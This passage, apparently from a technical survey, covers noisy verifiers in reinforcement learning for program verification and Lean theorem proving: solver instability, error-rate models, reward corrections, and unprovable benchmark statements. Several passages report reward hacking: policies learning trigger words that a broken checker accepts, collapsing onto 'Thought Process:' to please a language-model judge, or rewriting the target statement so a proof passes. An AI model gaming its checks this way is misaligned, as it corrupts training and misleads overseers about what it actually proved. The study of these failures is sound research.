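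Among queries that the solver finished in every order, those that took longer on average also varied more in running time relative to that average. In a few cases, the original order took nearly sixteen minutes while a better one took almost no time. A correct program whose conditions take close to the time limit is therefore at risk of timing out, both because it has little time to spare and because its running time is less predictable.

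None of these queries came from a policy in training. The rates could be higher or lower for programs that a model writes, so a developer would have to measure them.

### Making verdicts more repeatable

One remedy is to rewrite each query in a standard form before passing it to the solver. If every reordered or renamed version of a query had the same standard form, the solver would always receive the same input. Amrollahi and colleagues show that a method that achieves this exists, but that computing the standard form is at least as hard as graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks have the same structure), which has no known algorithm that is fast in all cases.

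They therefore built an approximate method. It first sorts the assertions by shape, ignoring the names the user chose. It then renames the symbols in order of appearance and sorts the assertions again. For example, x < y and p < q have the same shape, so their names can't affect where they go in the first sort. When assertions have the same shape, the method uses the roles their symbols play elsewhere in the query to order them.

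Amrollahi and colleagues made ten shuffled versions of each of nearly 58,000 queries and compared the solvers' total running times across the versions, with a penalty for unsolved queries. The rewriting reduced the variation in all 24 groups of queries and took less than 0.8% of the total time, but the size of the reduction differed a lot. For Z3 on one set of Dafny queries, the measure of variation fell from 264 to 60, but on a set of very large F\* queries it fell only from 559 to 545. In four of the six sets from program verification, the ten versions still had ten different forms after the rewriting, though the forms were more alike than before.

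Standard forms make the solver more consistent, but they don't make it faster on average. If the standard form of a query is slow to solve, the solver will time out on every version of that query. In training, this means that some correct programs that were occasionally rejected will always be rejected, while others will always pass.

Other tools remove irrelevant facts from a query or look for the axioms that cause instability. Shah and colleagues built Sundance with few heuristics so that users can understand why it succeeds or fails, but they left instability to future work. Whenever Sundance reports that a condition holds, it also writes a proof that a separate program can check. This would help with rewards because training software could store the proofs and use them to confirm an earlier pass without repeating the search, though it would have nothing comparable to store when Sundance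 fails to find a proof.

### A model of verifier noise

Two numbers describe how often a verifier is wrong. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of incorrect outputs that get a reward, and the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct outputs that get none. A correct output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. Let r\* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives. In the notation of Gupta and Joshi, with small changes:

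$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

J is the average difference in reward between a correct output and an incorrect one. Training subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves a signal J times as strong as a perfect verifier's. A sound checker that misses 20% of correct proofs has ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, so J = 0.8. If J is 0, as with a test suite that passes 30% of wrong programs and rejects 70% of correct ones, correct and incorrect outputs earn the same reward on average, which provides no useful training signal. If J is negative, training reinforces incorrect outputs.

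The scaling is exact only when the software does no more than subtract the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller when fewer outputs pass, and this makes up for part of the loss. For a theorem that the policy proves in 10% of its attempts, a sound checker with J = 0.8 gives about 88% of the full signal in a large group.

The model assumes that errors depend only on whether the output is correct, and that false positives and false negatives are interchangeable. Experiments suggest that the two kinds of error aren't interchangeable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation in which J was 0.3 in two runs. The run with mostly false negatives ended with a score of 16.0 and the run with mostly false positives with 14.6, compared with 20.8 without noise.

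### Running the check again

If a verdict is partly random, running the verifier several times can help. How to combine the results depends on which verdict is conclusive.

A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so one acceptance is enough to show that a proof is valid, even if other runs fail. If each run independently misses a correct proof 20% of the time, three runs all miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Using three runs instead of one therefore raises J from 0.8 to 0.992.

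A test suite is flaky if its result can change even though the program hasn't, for example because the tests use random inputs or depend on timing. Rerunning a flaky suite and accepting the first pass makes wrong programs more likely to get through. If a wrong program has a 10% chance of passing each run and the software runs the suite up to three times, the program gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

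Developers have a reason to repeat failed tests, because flaky suites reject correct programs too. Suppose that this happens in 5% of runs. The table compares four rules, assuming again that the runs are independent:

| Rule | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Accept if any of three runs passes | 27.1% | 0.01% | 0.73 |
| Accept only if all three pass | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
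| Accept if at least two pass | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.96 |

A majority vote is best by this measure, though a developer who worries more about false positives might require three passes. With a sound proof checker, a majority vote would be a mistake because it would reject a correct proof in 10.4% of cases instead of 0.8%, with no benefit.

These calculations depend on the runs being independent, and often they are not. A proof that always takes 70 seconds will exceed a 60-second limit in every run. Repeating a Z3 query with the same seed and a deterministic counter also gives the same result, so the software has to change the seed or shuffle the assertions between runs. Repetition helps if a busy server or an unlucky search path caused the failure, but a proof that is slow to check needs a longer limit.

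Errors can also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. When errors cluster, some groups of answers get accurate rewards and others get almost entirely wrong ones, a difference that isn't visible in the average error rate.

### How errors affect training

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers proof checkers, test suites, programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, and language models used as judges. Its main conclusion is that an error's harm depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can learn to cause it.

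Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final result if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

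False positives that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a deliberately broken checker. When it accepted every answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it accepted every answer that began with "Certainly", performance levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

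The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start of training and how much higher the trigger scored than the policy's other answers. If the policy never writes "python", training can't reinforce the word. Once some rollouts contain it and score higher than the rest of their group, each update makes it more common, so the next groups contain more examples to reinforce.

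Using a trusted verifier some of the time helped only partly. With one every ten steps, the policy eventually got past the plateau. Preventing the collapse required a trusted verifier every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has broken on purpose. With one language model as judge, 94% of a policy's outputs ended up as just the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Wrong programs that pass weak tests can be less harmful. In Zhang's experiment, described in an earlier section, the small models didn't learn to produce more of them.

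Error rates measured before training may also be out of date by the end. In a test outside reinforcement learning, one judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

The evidence is seriously limited because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics. Results on these models may make training look more tolerant of noise than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same 500 problems when its rewards were completely random, while Llama models gained little or got worse. According to the noise model, a policy should learn nothing from random rewards, for which J = 0. Researchers disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, and one possibility is that it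 had seen the problems before.

### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, the software can adjust for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so.

The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r with an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

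The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, but not in any single case. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a pass counts as 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a failure as −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. An incorrect answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.

In the update, the forward correction gives each passing rollout the weight ρ⁻ and each failing one ρ⁻ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and an incorrect one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update penalizes only incorrect answers, which moves the policy in the same direction as perfect rewards would. The method needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. Cai and colleagues estimated it during training by using a small language model to recheck a random sample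 of rejected answers.

Neither correction works if applied before the GRPO formula. Each only gives passes and failures new values, and the formula cancels that change, just as it does when failures get −1 instead of 0. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

In mathematics experiments with a real answer checker, the forward correction raised four models' average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training without it. The gain was much larger under an artificial noise pattern, in which the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Under this noise, uncorrected training lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

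The backward correction becomes unreliable as J shrinks, because dividing by J magnifies every random fluctuation. At J = 0.1, the corrected rewards for a pass and a failure differ by 10 instead of 1. Overestimating the error rates has a similar effect.

A more basic weakness is that both methods correct for average error rates, while the errors may follow a pattern. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make, and the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against a false positive that the policy can trigger. If every answer containing the word "python" passes, for example, the overall false-positive rate doesn't show which passing answers to distrust.

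A sound proof checker has ρ⁺ = 0, so the backward correction only multiplies every reward by the same number, which is 1.25 if the checker misses 20% of correct proofs. A slightly higher learning rate would have the same effect.

### What kind of error is a timeout?

A timeout on a correct proof is a false negative, and it can be random or systematic. If the proof usually takes 55 seconds and the limit is 60, server load or the solver's seed decides the verdict, and the error is close to random. If the proof takes 300 seconds because of its length or style, it fails every time, and the error is systematic.

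A developer can find out how common each kind is by rerunning a sample of timed-out proofs. The first rerun keeps the same time limit but uses a new seed or an idle machine, and the proofs that now pass had been unlucky. The second rerun gives the remaining proofs a much longer limit, and those that pass are systematically too slow. The EPFL researchers in the previous section went straight to the longer limit, so their results don't separate the two kinds.

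With a sound checker, neither kind of false negative can cause the collapse that false positives cause, as long as a timeout never earns more than a failure. Systematic false negatives still hurt training. In one answer-checker study described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training ended at 51.8% with the checker's ordinary mistakes and at 54.5% with its false negatives repaired.

With Dafny and Verus, a policy might also learn which names, orderings or hints happen to suit one version of Z3. These choices would earn rewards in training but could stop working when the solver changes. Changing the seed and shuffling the assertions during training would reward them less often, though no published experiment seems to have tested this.

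Correcting for timeouts would require separate error rates for different proofs. Suppose the checker rejects 1% of short correct proofs and 30% of long ones. Dividing a reward of 1 by the share of correct proofs accepted in each group would give 1.01 for a short proof that passes and 1.43 for a long one, so long proofs would no longer be at a disadvantage on average. But if every proof of a theorem takes longer than the limit, there are no passes to reweight, and the policy gets only zeros, as it would for a statement that has no proof.

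## What happens when the target has no proof?

Training sets for provers contain statements that have no proof, partly because the sets often include problems that a model translated into Lean and nobody checked.

### False, mistranslated and independent statements

Some statements have no proof because they are false. ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 Lean problems, includes a problem that describes the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the source swaps x and u. For the solution x = 0 and y = 1, for example, the left side is √3, or about 1.73, but the powers of 2 + √3 are 1, about 3.73 and larger numbers.

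In other cases the original problem is correct but the translation isn't. Problem 5164 in the FormalMath benchmark is about two sets of numbers, those of the form a² + 1 and those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The first set is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and the second is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so the second contains the first. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, and when subtracting these gives a negative result, Lean replaces it with 0. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b becomes 0 and the formula gives 5. The second set becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which doesn't contain 2, so the formal statement is false.

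A statement is independent of a set of axioms if they can neither prove nor disprove it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The hypothesis is also independent of Lean's axioms.

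If the target statement is false, a disproof settles it, and the software can stop trying to prove it. If the statement is a mistranslation of the original problem, a disproof shows only that the translation is false, so someone has to translate the problem again. If the statement is independent of the axioms, it can't be proved or disproved without a new axiom.

### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, which together contain about 10,300 statements. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings, such as that a divisor might be zero. For 398 findings, the checks could certify mechanically that something was wrong. Half of these (199) are axioms in ProverBench's files, which let a prover assume a fact without proving it. Another 79 are counterexamples, each of which proves a statement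 false.

Several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, so these totals aren't error rates. In the full version of FormalMath, the largest of the five, the tool found 55 counterexamples among 5,560 statements, or about 1%. It tried only small cases, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10, so more of the statements may be false.

A mistranslation can also make a statement too easy. Another FormalMath problem assumes that, for every n, certain numbers attached to the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. The original problem is about positive n, but the Lean version includes n = 0. Lean's library defines 0 as having no divisors, so at n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1, and any conclusion follows.

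Mistranslations of both kinds seem to be much more common than certified defects. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses an audit called Ground False, which labels 204 of the 367 statements in the original version of the ProofNet benchmark as incorrect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tool certified only five defects in that version. The 204 include statements that are provable but differ in meaning from the informal original, so the number with no proof is between five and 204.

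Mei and Douglas combine a language model's judgement with two mechanical checks. One evaluates formulas at sample points. The other replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works, which would suggest that the assumptions contradict each other. On ProofNet, 9.2% of the statements that passed all the checks were incorrect, compared with 14.8% when a language model judged them alone. The combined method also flagged 14.7% of the correct statements.

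### What do repeated failures show?

Suppose a policy proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts. All eight rollouts in a group then fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%. If the statement had no proof, all eight would always fail, so eight failures are very weak evidence that no proof exists. If 5% of the statements in a training set have no proof and the policy proves each of the others in 2% of its attempts, eight failures raise the chance that a statement has no proof from 5% to only 5.8%.

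More attempts reduce the chance of missing a proof, but slowly. A theorem with a 2% success rate per attempt still has a 5% chance of remaining unproved after about 149 attempts, and one with a 0.1% success rate has the same chance after about 3,000. The success rate also depends on how the prover works. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a Lean prover from ByteDance that needed a budget of 8,192 attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, a budget equivalent to at most 256 attempts was enough.

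In a small experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit corrected by hand 20 benchmark statements that had no proof because of certified defects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals. DeepSeek-Prover solved only three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover only two, so each prover failed on at least 17 of the 20 problems both before and after the correction.

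### What does the policy learn from an impossible target?

With GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails doesn't change the policy, so failing to prove a false statement doesn't make the policy less likely to use tactics that may work for other theorems. But if one prompt in ten has no proof, about a tenth of the rollouts and checks are wasted.

This is no longer true if the reward depends on anything besides the verdict. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reward of about 0.2 for the correct output format and a larger one for the verdict. If all eight proofs fail but one has the wrong format, the GRPO formula gives that one an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The update is as large as if one proof had passed, but it only trains formatting. Ji, Liu and colleagues avoid this by discarding every group in which no proof passes, a rule they take from the GRPO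 variant DAPO.

A policy might also earn a reward by proving something other than the target. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that provers often rewrite the formal statement while working on a proof. Without a penalty, the share of proofs with an altered statement rose from 42.9% to 74.1% over four steps of training, so the reward for such proofs was reduced from 1 to 0.5. But if the other 15 proofs in a group of 16 fail and earn 0, the GRPO formula gives the altered one an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 1 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. An altered proof is most likely to be the only success in its group when the original statement has no proof, since no honest attempt can pass. A loophole in the checking set-up is dangerous for the same reason, because every rewarded proof of a false statement is a false positive. Comparing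 the submitted statement with the original prevents rewards for altered statements, but it doesn't close loopholes in the checking set-up.

Training methods with a critic behave differently, because they subtract the critic's prediction instead of the group's average reward. Suppose the critic gives a false statement a 30% chance of success. Each failed attempt then has an advantage of −0.3, and the update makes all of them less likely. On average, though, these changes cancel out. If the policy writes attempt y with probability π(y) and the critic predicts b, the expected update is

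$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,(0-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = -b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A group of eight is a small sample, so a single update still moves the policy in a random direction. This noise shrinks as the critic learns to predict 0 for the statement.

Unprovable statements can distort the critic's predictions. The false version of the FormalMath problem differs from a true one only in the type of number it uses. Suppose that the policy proves the true version 60% of the time, that both versions are equally common in training, and that the critic can't tell them apart. It will then predict a 30% chance of success for both. If the software subtracts this prediction only from the reward for a whole attempt, the error does no systematic harm, because a baseline that depends only on the statement doesn't change the average update. But if the software also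 uses the critic to score unfinished proofs, the critic may undervalue good partial proofs of the true version. *Seed-Prover* uses VAPO, a training method with a critic, but doesn't report how unprovable statements affected it.

Other systems train only on successes. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open-source prover whose single network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. During reinforcement learning, only successful proofs become new training examples. The policy in *Aristotle* (2025), a report on another Lean prover, also learns from proofs that a search has found. Training this way keeps a network from learning anything wrong from failed attempts at a false statement. But NanoProof has to extrapolate its estimates for dead ends, because its network has learned only from states that led to a proof.

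### Searching for a proof and a disproof

A prover can get a conclusive verdict on a false statement by proving its negation. The negation of the FormalMath statement is that the second set does not properly contain the first, which the prover can prove using the number 2. The prover can work on a statement and its negation side by side and stop when either attempt succeeds. If the axioms are consistent, at most one of the two has a proof, so if Lean accepted proofs of both, the checking set-up would have to be faulty.

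If both searches go through all possible proofs in order of length, one will eventually succeed whenever the axioms settle the statement. For a theory whose axioms settle every statement, such as the elementary theory of the real numbers, this gives a decision procedure. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's axioms, if consistent, leave some statements unsettled, and both searches run forever on those statements.

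Adding a third search, for evidence of independence, doesn't solve the problem, because no program can confirm the independence of every independent statement. If one could, we could run it alongside the searches for a proof and a disproof, and one of the three would always stop. We would then know whether the statement was provable, disprovable or independent. This would decide provability, which Church proved impossible. Independence is therefore not even semi-decidable, although mathematicians can prove that particular statements are independent, as Gödel and Cohen did.

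With the limited budgets of training, the statements that stay unknown still include provable, false and independent ones.

Searching for disproofs also takes a lot of compute. When the axioms settle a statement, only one of the statement and its negation has a proof, so a prover that divides its attempts equally between the two wastes half of them until it finds a proof of one. If 90% of the statements are provable, a prover that never tried to disprove anything would waste only 10% of its attempts. But a disproof removes a false statement from the queue, and the policy can learn from it because it is also a proof of the negation.

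*Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses two models to disprove statements by counterexample. One reasons in ordinary language to propose a counterexample, and the other writes a Lean proof that it works. After fine-tuning, the system outperformed existing approaches by 14.2 to 24.4 percentage points.

For each of the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. Those it proves become lemmas for the main proof.

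### AlphaProof's scheduler

During training, AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues) lists its settings in supplementary tables. In the main training run, half of its attempts were to disprove a statement. A scheduler called the matchmaker chose which statement to try next, using a weight for each of four categories.

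The tables don't define the categories. The meanings below are a likely reading, based on Kripner and Straka's description of the version they built for NanoProof:

| Category | Likely meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | New, or proved in some attempts but not reliably | 1.0 |
| Undecided | Neither proved nor disproved after eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
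| Disproved | The negation has a proof | 0 |

If all four categories had the same number of statements, about 91% of attempts would go to interesting ones, 9% to undecided ones and 0.1% to fully proved ones. Disproved statements can safely have a weight of 0 because a disproof is final, but undecided ones need a positive weight because the policy may learn to prove them later.

Many hard theorems will end up in the undecided category. If half of the policy's attempts are disproof attempts and it proves a theorem in 2% of the rest, it succeeds in 1% of all attempts. The chance that it has no success in eight attempts is about 92%. A false statement may leave the category sooner. With the same split, if 20% of disproof attempts succeed, the chance of a disproof within eight attempts is about 57%. The scheduler never selects a disproved statement again.

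The scheduler also gave each statement a longer search after every failure. AlphaProof builds a tree of partial proofs, and in each simulation it selects a point in the tree and tries new tactics there. The first attempt at a statement had 250 simulations. Each failure multiplied this number by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000, which a statement reached after 27 failures. By then, the prover could have run about 100,000 simulations on it.

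Undecided statements can therefore use a lot of computation even though the scheduler rarely selects them. At the limit, an attempt has 64 times as many simulations as a first attempt. The scheduler selects an undecided statement a tenth as often as an interesting one, so over the same period the undecided statement can use 6.4 times as much computation as an interesting statement with the starting budget. An independent statement would stay in the queue and keep using computation at this rate until training ended.

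The budget grew faster in AlphaProof's test-time training, in which the prover practises on variants of a single difficult problem. It started at 125 simulations and doubled after each failure, so it would reach 16,000 after seven failures. The supplementary tables list these settings but don't compare them with alternatives, so it is unclear how much the disproof attempts or the growing budget contributed.

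### Filtering statements by pass rate

A simpler approach is to try each statement several times and leave out those with no successes. Ji and colleagues made eight attempts at each statement before training and kept only those with one to four successes, which left about 3,800 statements for one of their provers and 1,700 for the other.

The filter removes false statements, but it also removes 85% of theorems that the policy proves in 2% of attempts. Training used groups of 24 rollouts, and 38% of those groups would have had at least one success on such a theorem, so the filter discards some theorems that the policy could have learned from. Since the filter runs only once, it can't restore a theorem when the policy improves.

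*Seed-Prover* removes only problems that the policy proves more than a quarter of the time, and mentions no minimum success rate. For problems that are too hard, it adds easier variants to the training set. The policy therefore gets more chances to prove hard theorems, but it may also make many attempts at statements that have no proof.

Wang and colleagues measure the pass rate again in each round, on new statements. One model combines two existing problems into a harder one, another translates it into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts. The prover then learns only from statements it proved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts.

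The composer's own reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts in which the prover succeeds without changing the statement, but it is 0 if every attempt fails. Without this exception, the composer could get the full reward by posing false statements. Wang and colleagues explain that a statement on which every attempt fails is either too difficult or unsolvable, and the reward is the same in both cases.

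This affects which problems the composer learns to pose. If the prover has a probability q of proving a statement in each attempt, the composer's expected reward is

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^{16}$$

The first term is the average of 1 − p, and the second subtracts the reward the composer would have received when all 16 attempts fail. The expected reward is highest, about 0.78, when q is about 17%. It is 0.50 for a theorem that the prover proves half the time but only 0.26 for one that it proves 2% of the time. The reward therefore discourages the composer from proposing very hard theorems as well as false ones.

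In the experiment, the problems became harder but not impossible. An untrained copy of the prover wrote correct proofs in 29.2% of its attempts on the first set of problems but only 7.7% on the last. The prover that trained alongside the composer still succeeded in 21.8% of its attempts on the last set. Its results show that many of those problems had proofs, whereas the untrained copy's decline alone could have meant that more of the problems were false.

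### Open problems that stay undecided

Most statements remain without a verdict when the targets are open research problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write Lean proofs and can call AlphaProof for help with individual steps. They ran it on all 353 Lean statements then available from a catalogue of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. The other 344 (97.5%) were still undecided when the search reached its limit of 3,000 episodes, which are long working sessions with a language model.

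In at least some of these searches, the system could try to either prove or disprove the statement. In Problem 125, for example, the question is whether a certain set of numbers has positive density, meaning roughly that it makes up a nonzero share of all whole numbers. The Lean file left the answer blank, so the system could fill in "true" or "false" and prove its choice. It proved that the answer is "false". AlphaProof also returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each step, and the system stores any disproofs so that it doesn't try the same false step again.

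Some mistranslations came to light only because the system solved the mistranslated problems. It first solved problem 125 and part of problem 741 using the wrong definition of density, then solved both again after the statements were corrected. If the wrong definition had made the problems unprovable instead, the system might have failed on them as it did on 344 others, and the error would have stayed hidden. In a separate run on 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, which a model had translated into Lean, the system first had to prove that each definition gave the right opening terms. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and that had no earlier proof.

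A disproof helped with another open problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system had proved a version for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones, and the system could not prove that version. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample, which the system proved correct in Lean.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried weaker provers on the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved. AlphaProof alone solved none of them, using about 64 hours of computing on specialised chips per problem. A simpler version of the system solved all nine with a strong language model but none with smaller models. Nobody could have told from the failed attempts alone that these nine statements were provable rather than false or independent.

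## Can an estimate of provability replace the missing verdict?

A search that runs out of budget produces no verdict, but it may have come close to a proof. A provability estimate is a learned prediction of how likely a goal is to be proved. Some provers instead predict the proof's length or how much computation it will take to find. Researchers call the part of a prover that makes these predictions its critic or value function.

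### Chance of a proof or length of a proof

A prover that works one tactic at a time builds a tree of goals. A goal needs only one successful tactic, but if that tactic splits the goal into subgoals, the prover has to prove them all. The tree soon becomes too large to explore in full, so the critic helps decide where to look next.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic that estimates the probability that the prover can prove a given goal. The search values a tactic by multiplying the estimates for the subgoals it leaves, so a tactic that leaves two subgoals rated 0.9 and 0.5 gets a value of 0.45. This treats the subgoals as independent, which is a simplification.

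AlphaProof's critic predicts the number of tactics still needed. When a goal splits into subgoals, Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 2 and 10 more tactics, and another leaves two that need 6 each. Both leave 12 tactics in total, but the second ranks higher in the search because its longest branch is 6 rather than 10. The search converts a distance of d tactics into a score of 0.99 to the power d − 1, which is 0.91 for 10 tactics and 0.61 for 50.

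The chance that a statement has a proof is different from how long the proof would be. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n looks as if it might have a short proof, but it has none because it is false at n = 40. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a prover with one critic that estimates the chance of a proof and another that estimates how far away the proof is, because the first estimate doesn't indicate the second.

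### How search results become training data

After each search, Lample and colleagues label a goal in the tree 1 if it was proved. They label it 0 if the proof checker, such as Lean, rejected every tactic the policy suggested, or if every accepted tactic led to such a dead end. Any other goal that the search visited often enough gets the average value the search computed for its best tactic. This average depends partly on the critic's earlier predictions.

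Only the label 1 is certain. A 0 means that the policy ran out of suggestions, and a different tactic might have worked.

Lample and colleagues also tried labelling every unproved goal 0. They compared the results on 160 mathematical identities, such as a formula for cosh(3x), and on Metamath, a proof language with a large library of theorems:

| Critic | Identities proved during training | Metamath validation theorems | Metamath test theorems |
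|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for undecided goals | 78.1% | 68.6% | 57.4% |
| 0 for all unproved goals | 63.1% | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| No critic | 65.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |

On the identities, training a critic to count every unproved goal as a failure worked worse than using no critic at all. Lample and colleagues call these labels too pessimistic. But on Metamath, this critic did almost as well as the better one, so the harm depends on the kind of problem.

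AlphaProof avoids false zeros by discarding failed attempts. Its network learns values only from complete proofs and disproofs, most of them its own and the rest human-written proofs from Mathlib. It therefore learns how long a proof is likely to be if the prover finds one. Disproofs enter the training data as proofs of the negation, so they don't teach the network to recognise hopeless goals. Hubert and colleagues also give the critic's prediction error only a thousandth of the weight of the policy's in training.

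Even a successful proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, because a shorter one may exist. Kripner and Straka therefore try to remove unnecessary tactics before they store a proof. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

*Aristotle* describes a prover in which a single language model both suggests tactics and estimates values, with a marker in the prompt to select the task. Its value function learns from proven goals and from nearby goals that the system has disproved or failed to prove "after significant effort". The disproved and unproven goals provide examples of bad positions, which AlphaProof's critic lacks, but they mix goals that are certainly false with goals that may only be hard. The paper has no experiment that separates the two.

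Training on comparisons requires a weaker claim about failures. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a value function on pairs of proof attempts. If repeated repairs of a failed attempt never led to a proof, the training data ranks that attempt below starting again from scratch. The ranking could still be wrong, since one more repair might have succeeded. The latest value function also guides the search that produces the next round of data, so an attempt it wrongly rates as poor will get fewer repairs, which makes the error harder to detect.

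### Failures as incomplete data

Statisticians call data censored when some subjects have not yet reached the event of interest. Suppose a factory tests ten light bulbs for 1,000 hours. Four fail, after 200, 400, 600 and 800 hours, and six are still burning at the end. The average life of the four failed bulbs is 500 hours, but that leaves out the six that lasted longest. Counting those six as failures at 1,000 hours raises the average to 800, which is still too low. If bulbs fail at a constant rate, the best estimate is the total burning time divided by the number of failures, or 8,000/4 = 2,000 hours.

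For a prover, the event is finding a proof, and an unproved goal is like a bulb that is still burning. If we train a critic only on successes and read its output as the expected search length for any goal, we repeat the mistake behind the 500-hour average. But every bulb eventually fails, whereas some goals have no proof. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients, who then never relapse.

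Suppose that a share π of goals is provable and that each attempt at a provable goal succeeds with probability q. The probabilities of the two possible observations are:

$$P(\text{first proof at attempt } k) = \pi q(1-q)^{k-1}$$

$$P(\text{no proof in } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-\pi) + \pi(1-q)^n$$

The second line includes goals that have no proof as well as provable goals on which the prover was unlucky. The timing of the successes helps to separate them. If the prover is still finding proofs at a steady rate when the budget runs out, many provable goals probably remain. If it found nearly all of its proofs early, more attempts would probably find few others. But provable goals with a tiny success rate produce almost no proofs within the budget, so they look the same in the data as goals with no proof.

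The estimate therefore measures provability by a particular prover with a particular budget. If the policy improves, old failures become poor evidence of what it can prove now. The reason a search stopped also matters, because a prover that stops searching early on goals with low estimates will record more failures on them, and a critic trained on those failures may produce estimates that are too low.

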